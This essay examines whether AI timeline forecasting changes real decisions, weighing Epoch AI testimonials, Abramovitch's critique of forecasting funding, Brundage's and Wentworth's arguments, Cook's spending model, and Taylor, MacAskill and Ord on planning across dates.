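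Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how fast AI software had been improving, and put the estimate into a new model of timelines and takeoff. Epoch's data therefore helped produce another forecast, and the benefit depends on what readers did with that forecast.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said the company was using a method called Rosetta Stone to understand its unreleased models. The method, developed by Epoch and Google DeepMind researchers, puts AI models on a common scale even if they took different tests. Shah said this supported "a wide variety of decision-making", but he didn't say what any of the decisions were. His colleagues were also trying to extend the method to forecast dangerous capabilities, though he wasn't yet sure they would use the result.

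Philip Fox of the KIRA Center and his colleagues relied heavily on Epoch's database of computing clusters for a report on Germany's AI compute strategy. They used the database to compare Germany's capacity with the rest of the world's, and Fox says the report informed conversations with senior policymakers. This is the clearest example of Epoch's data reaching a government, but Fox does not say what came of those conversations.

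A smaller example fits Grace's argument about having light in the corridor. Adam Kaufman, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, had an AI model turn Epoch's statistics into a large set of flashcards. He said they helped him refine his picture of AI and make quick estimates. Knowing these numbers may well improve dozens of his small choices each year, but he'd struggle to list them.

Epoch chose whom to ask and which answers to print, so people who found the work useless were unlikely to appear. The replies are therefore evidence of what the work can be useful for, but not of how often it is useful. They show that well-placed people have used Epoch's figures in their own analyses, but none of the respondents named a law, grant or company policy that would have been different without Epoch.

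### The dispute over forecasting money

In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch argued that funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, should stop paying for forecasting. He doesn't object to it as a hobby, and was himself the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year and has made tens of thousands of dollars on real-money markets. He estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and said it could not point to demonstrably better decisions as a result.

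Abramovitch compared this with the movement's other spending. Animal welfare campaigners can count the hens no longer in cages, and a malaria charity can estimate the lives it has saved. He accepted that it had been reasonable to bet on forecasting because the benefits might have been huge, but argued that a funder who makes such bets must stop funding the ones that don't succeed. He suspected that forecasting survives because its supporters enjoy being right when others are wrong, and mistake the game for useful work.

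He mainly criticised prediction markets and projects that average many people's probabilities on precisely worded questions. Epoch's chip counts and data centre maps are a different kind of work. AI Impacts' surveys are more similar, since they also average many people's guesses, though they have cost far less than the platforms he criticised. But his demand for an example of a decision that forecasting improved applies to both organisations.

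Rosenberg, of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that many of the best cases are confidential. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards they need as their models become more capable, and had advised senior US national security officials. Outsiders can't check whether the companies or officials would have acted differently without the institute's work.

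Rosenberg gave one example that outsiders can partly check. Forecasters in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks, and found that this progress would do little to settle their disagreements about AI's impact. He said this partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and its public announcement cites the tournament.

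That is better evidence than any of Epoch's testimonials, because it identifies the finding, the funder and the programme that followed. The useful finding was that existing tests would soon stop being informative, rather than a date for AGI, and it gave a funder a clear reason to pay for new tests. But the tournament only partly inspired the programme, and Coefficient Giving might have funded better benchmarks anyway.

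Rosenberg agreed with some of the criticism. He said the benefits of this kind of research are spread thinly and very hard to measure. He had also been disappointed by how often experts and skilled forecasters underestimated progress in AI. He thought it was fair to compare this research with the work of groups that produce public information, such as Epoch. If that comparison is right, Epoch's benefits will be just as hard to measure.

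One critic of Rosenberg's reply thought the institute might have made AI companies' safety policies worse, because its forecasters take the danger too lightly. Grace and colleagues report that in a 2022 study, superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists have largely agreed, though that agreement is reassuring only if the specialists are right.

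## Arguments that more precise forecasts would change few decisions

### Brundage's case

Miles Brundage (2022), in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, argued roughly that if people who use forecasts struggle to name a decision that a forecast changed, there may be few such decisions. He had worked in AI policy for a decade, including about four years at OpenAI. He had contributed to forecasts himself and didn't want everyone to stop, but he thought further work would bring diminishing returns.

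Brundage thought timeline research had already delivered most of its value by showing that AGI this century is a serious possibility. A survey of AI researchers was very useful when nobody had done a good one in decades. By 2022 there were credible surveys, a book by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, and government reports that mentioned AGI without dismissing it. Brundage thought that slightly more and better evidence of the same kind wouldn't persuade the remaining doubters, and that policy could go ahead without them. By this reasoning, a new forecast wouldn't change beliefs enough to change a decision. Researchers' expectations did change a great deal over the next year or so, but probably because of ChatGPT and GPT-4 rather than better forecasts.

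Brundage also doubted that people can do much with a warning. He and his colleagues at OpenAI knew what work was under way, so they were confident that language and image generation would improve a lot between 2020 and 2022, but this didn't help them prepare much. They still had to coordinate with other organisations, get the attention of people who had ignored the earlier forecasts, and study particular systems, some of whose risks he thinks nobody could have anticipated. He saw no reason why AGI would be very different. His example is a good one because OpenAI's staff had better information than most outside forecasters could offer. But two years is a short warning. A new regulator or doctoral programme takes longer than that to produce anything, so it might gain more from a longer warning.

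His most important claim is that most of the necessary actions don't depend on the date. He accepted that AGI in one year and AGI in a hundred years call for different plans. Within a more reasonable range, he thought the options ranked much the same whatever the date, and that people should assess risks more rigorously, improve norms about publishing AI research, help AI developers coordinate, get competent people into companies and governments, start serious regulation, and do basic safety and policy research.

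That robustness comes partly from how broad the items are. "Basic safety research" belongs on the list for any date, but a researcher still has to choose a project. One technical researcher replied that with five years left they would scale up today's most promising methods, with ten they would look for conceptual progress to scale up later, and with twenty they would spend more time mentoring people and clarifying the problem. The researcher thought the ratio between dates mattered more than the gap, so five years versus ten is an important difference but twenty versus twenty-five is not. They guessed that a quarter to a half of AI safety researchers would find better timelines useful for choosing projects, but they agreed with Brundage about most high-level strategy.

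*AGI Timelines in Governance* replied to Brundage that a difference of more than a couple of years does change which actions are right, and that governance work should look very different if AGI is five to ten years away than if it is further off. In the discussion, its author said that plans for AGI before 2030 shouldn't rely much on national governments, and preferred to work on how AI companies govern themselves. A critic thought governments would be central to any technology that powerful, whenever it arrived. People who agreed about the date could therefore still disagree about strategy, because the advice also depended on a prediction about governments.

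Brundage said that to change his mind, he would want several historical cases in which people had sensibly changed their plans because of timeline work, in ways that the older evidence couldn't have justified. He also asked for realistic examples in which different plausible dates lead to different policy conclusions, or for signs that timeline work greatly helps other valuable work. None of the testimonials that Epoch AI collected names a changed plan, so they don't meet his first request.

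A copy of the essay on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, opens with "I no longer stand by this post". This isn't good evidence that Brundage changed his mind, because the note is probably from whoever shared the essay. The original has no such note, and the copy is a link post with an added remark about which forecasting report the remark's writer now trusts.

### When the date changes the budget

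In the most serious reply under Brundage's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that some interventions could use up nearly all the money in the effective altruism movement, and that their cost-benefit calculations include the probability of powerful AI in a given period. Doubling the probability of AGI in the next ten years justifies spending twice as much for the same result. To use invented figures, a project might be worth $10 billion if AGI arrives within ten years and nothing otherwise. It is then worth $1 billion at a 10% chance of AGI and $2 billion at 20%, so if it costs $1.5 billion, it is worth funding at 20% but not at 10%.

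Shulman's examples were funding a preferred AI lab, chip production, US political spending, and expensive pandemic defences, which funders compare with spending on AI. Brundage conceded that funding a lab or buying computing power could depend on timelines more than his policy examples did, and said he would include it as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the essay. But he thought such spending might also make sense on longer timelines. If it was a bad idea, he expected the reason to be something other than timelines, such as more competition between labs.

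Another comment applied similar arithmetic to work outside AI, arguing that a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important if the median date for AGI is 20 years away. This assumes that the technology is worth nothing once AGI arrives. A 20-year median means a 50% chance that AGI still hasn't arrived at year 20, and that chance must be lower at year 30. If the yearly risk of AGI arriving is constant, the chance that it hasn't arrived halves every 20 years, so the technology keeps 0.5^(30/20), or about 35%, of its value. It keeps 12.5% with a ten-year median and about 59% with a 40-year median.

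Suppose a funder must choose between the 30-year project and a quick one worth a quarter as much. The 30-year project is the better choice if the median forecast for AGI is 20 years away, and the worse one if it is ten. A forecast could therefore change what a funder does about crop science, for example, even if it changed nothing about AI policy. This comparison assumes that AGI wipes out all the project's value, which is too strong for many technologies. The date would matter less if some of the value survived.

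Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, tried to estimate how much a funder gains from more accurate timelines. The model extends Cook and Corlouer (2022), *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which examines how fast funders should spend to improve the chance that AGI goes well. Cook compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, to a medium one, with a median of 2039. A funder who went from near certainty in the medium timeline to near certainty in the short one, and changed its spending to match, would raise the expected success of its plan by about 40%. The opposite shift would raise it by about 20%. But shifts in confidence of less than ten percentage points brought almost no gain, and even going from 40% to 60% brought very little.

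Small shifts in opinion matter so little here because a funder can adjust its spending rate gradually, while the funder in the earlier example had to choose between programmes A and B. Close to the best rate, small errors do little harm because the loss typically grows with the square of the error. If a complete reversal of opinion is worth 40%, a shift a tenth as large is therefore worth about 0.4%.

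Cook's parameters are guesses, so the percentages are only illustrative. Cook and Corlouer also tentatively concluded from the model that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were spending 3% at most. If the conclusion is right, they should have spent faster on either timeline, which supports Brundage's view.

*Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* argues that more forecasting is wasteful when someone's estimates already favour direct work and they are unlikely to find evidence that would change this. The essay responded to the Future Fund, a grantmaker that offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its own probabilities, including the chance of AGI by 2043. A commenter replied that the Future Fund might spend almost all its money on AI if it came to think catastrophe was very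 likely. The essay's author agreed that such specifics would probably outweigh the general arguments in most cases.

### Wentworth's 18 months

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth made a narrower claim than Brundage, about choosing alignment research. He estimated that a team could build, test and deploy the best current idea for aligning AI in about 18 months, and probably in less than six. If takeoff is further away than that, he argued, researchers should improve their basic understanding and look for better ideas, whether they have ten years or a hundred.

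Wentworth allowed a longer window of about five years for recruitment. A brilliant student who needs three to five years of study is worth recruiting only if there is enough time afterward to use what they learned. Otherwise it is better to hire someone experienced, even if that person is already near the limit of their ability. Beyond these windows, Wentworth denied that different dates would change how the options rank. He explicitly excluded takeoff speed from the claim.

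Daniel Paleka objected that when the first dangerous AI systems arrive is strong evidence about whether they will resemble current ones. Methods for understanding today's models might fail completely on a different architecture, so a researcher who expects AGI in thirty years should be warier of specialising in them. Wentworth agreed that the architecture matters and thought timeline work was valuable mainly as evidence about it, but he thought forecasters should then study the architecture directly. Zach Stein-Perlman warned that readers would take "not relevant to alignment research" to mean "not relevant", although people in policy considered timelines quite relevant to their decisions.

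Wentworth was also sceptical of Shulman's examples. If someone bought up all the AI chips, he argued, prices would rise within months and production within about two years, while buying the chip companies would bring in new competitors within about five. Such a plan would be clearly attractive only if AGI were about five years away or less. This argument limits when buying chips makes sense, but it doesn't cover political spending or pandemic defences.

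In 2022, Wentworth said that most people who estimated timelines were very confident that takeoff wouldn't happen in the next 18 months. Eighteen months from now is June 2028, and Lifland and colleagues expect an automated AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, Wentworth's exception for takeoff within 18 months applies, and more researchers should be getting the best existing ideas into use.

Other forecasters disagree by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026) reports on a panel polled that April and May about a broader milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. A commenter on Brundage's essay cared little about moderate differences in the odds. Someone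 there asked about 50% by 2050 versus 50% by 2027, which is close to the gap between forecasters now.

Wentworth's condition for the exception was only a "nontrivial probability" of takeoff by mid-2028, which a median forecast of 2050 allows. Suppose the panel gave takeoff by mid-2028 a 2% chance and Lifland and colleagues gave it 50%. A researcher who trusted the panel nine times as much would still arrive at 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%. Wentworth gave no threshold, but 7% is a lot for an event that might kill everyone. Anyone who gives the short forecasts even a little weight probably has to accept that the exception applies. A more precise forecast would then help decide how many researchers should switch, though it might not change whether any of them should.

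### Interventions for any date

In 2025 Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argued, like Brundage, that the best option does not depend on the date, and that people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should choose interventions that work on any timeline. She called a plan "too finicky" if every small update to the forecasts affects it. She thought it had been clear for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close. Her own intervention is a campaign for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, until it is safe to continue.

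Elmore had seen people give up promising projects because the benefits might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for faster but worse projects. She thought they were treating the median forecast date for AGI as a deadline, and ignoring both the good a project does before its benefits peak and the large chance that AGI comes later than the median.

That mistake is more a reason to use forecasts properly than to ignore them. Her own case also depends on timing, because the judgment that a risk is "too close" is a rough timeline. If AGI were certainly a century away, an immediate pause would sacrifice a lot and the case for it would be much weaker. She can still argue that the existing evidence is strong enough to justify a pause, and that nothing forecasters are likely to find would change that.

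The strongest reply to Elmore's post agreed that people rely too much on medians, but denied that everyone already knows enough. The commenter wrote that most of the people who could take the most important actions don't expect dramatic AI within a decade, and that forecasts grounded in data had already brought the subject to governments' attention. Elmore answered that there was enough evidence to convince the public, that elites would become more receptive once the public was worried, and that forecasts cause panic and invite people to quibble over details.

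The reply is awkward for Elmore because governments would have to impose a pause. She may not need a better forecast to choose her intervention, but she may need one to persuade the people who could carry it out. Neither side offered much evidence on whether a public campaign would persuade them sooner.

### From dates to leverage

By 2026 some people planning around AI were asking in which timelines their work would make the most difference. According to a summary of the arguments posted on the EA Forum, this question had received far less attention than how likely each timeline is. If AGI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on it, so each person's work will matter more, and they can better predict which companies and politicians will be important. If it comes late, junior researchers will have become senior, and slow work such as building a movement or negotiating a treaty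 will have had time to succeed.

An essay reposted on the same forum gives an example of how much this can matter. Someone is considering a two-year master's degree, from January 2027 to December 2028, that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, they can work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. The two options are then equal, because 5 × 1.4 = 7.

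The essay then replaces the single date with estimates of when the important decisions about AI will happen: 15% before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036, and 40% later. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had endorsed these estimates in conversation. Over the years that the degree affects, getting it scores 1.4 × 45 = 63, and going straight to work scores 15 + 45 = 60. The essay next counts work before 2029 as three times as effective as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 as a third as effective. Rescaled to total 100, the weights become 44, 43 and 13. The degree now scores about 60 and going straight to work scores 87. These multipliers reversed the answer even though the forecast of when decisions will happen stayed the same, and the essay's author admits that they could be totally wrong.

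Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, considers full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. The value of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. How good that future would be also depends on when AI comes. If it comes very early, a handful of people might seize control of it. If it comes late, Taylor and MacAskill think authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence over the future.

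Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities: avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or bargaining. Multiplying these, Taylor gets 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21 for 2027 and 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 ≈ 0.27 for 2035. By these numbers, someone should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in that case than in the 2035 case. With MacAskill's estimates, the threshold is 54%.

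Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well clear that bar, so they should focus on short timelines. They think funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. They tentatively suggest that people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, focus on 2045, since the world is more likely to have avoided a takeover if AI comes late. So people who agree about the probabilities may still need to plan for different dates.

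These comparisons cover only leverage, and a planner has to multiply them by the probability of each date. Suppose a funder could do 1.5 times as much good in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one. With a 40% chance of 2027 and a 20% chance of 2035, the 2027 scenario still has the higher expected value, by 0.40 to 0.30. If the chance of 2027 falls to 25%, the 2035 scenario does, by 0.30 to 0.25. Forecasts are therefore still useful when leverage differs, but a date alone can't settle the choice. The leverage estimates are also very uncertain. Taylor and MacAskill say that if they had made them on a different day, they might have found the future most valuable on short timelines.

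The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. He thinks informed people disagree too much for anyone to justify a narrow forecast, and that this uncertainty is unlikely to be resolved before the forecast events happen. If he is right, further forecasting is unlikely to change beliefs enough to settle most choices. Individual forecasters are often very uncertain too, as the ranges below show.

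| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI outdoes top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, depending on the author |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, before that update | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
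| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, assuming it happens this century |

The rows use different milestones, so they aren't strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of two decades. In the older forecast, Kokotajlo gave AI a 28% chance of reaching his milestone during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% after that. Ord points out that planning only for the most likely term would mean ignoring almost two-thirds of the probability.

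He thinks the world at large does too little to prepare for AI arriving soon, while people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. He had once ruled out writing another book because AGI seemed too close. A book takes about five years to have its effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after taking AI into account.

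Small changes in the forecast would not change the result of that calculation, but some forecasts within the range of current expert opinion would. If the chance of transformative AI within five years were 70%, the book would keep only 30% of its value, and a quick project half as good would be the better choice. An author who gave equal weight to the 20% and 70% forecasts would put the chance at 45%, so the book would keep 55% of its value and be slightly better than the quick project.
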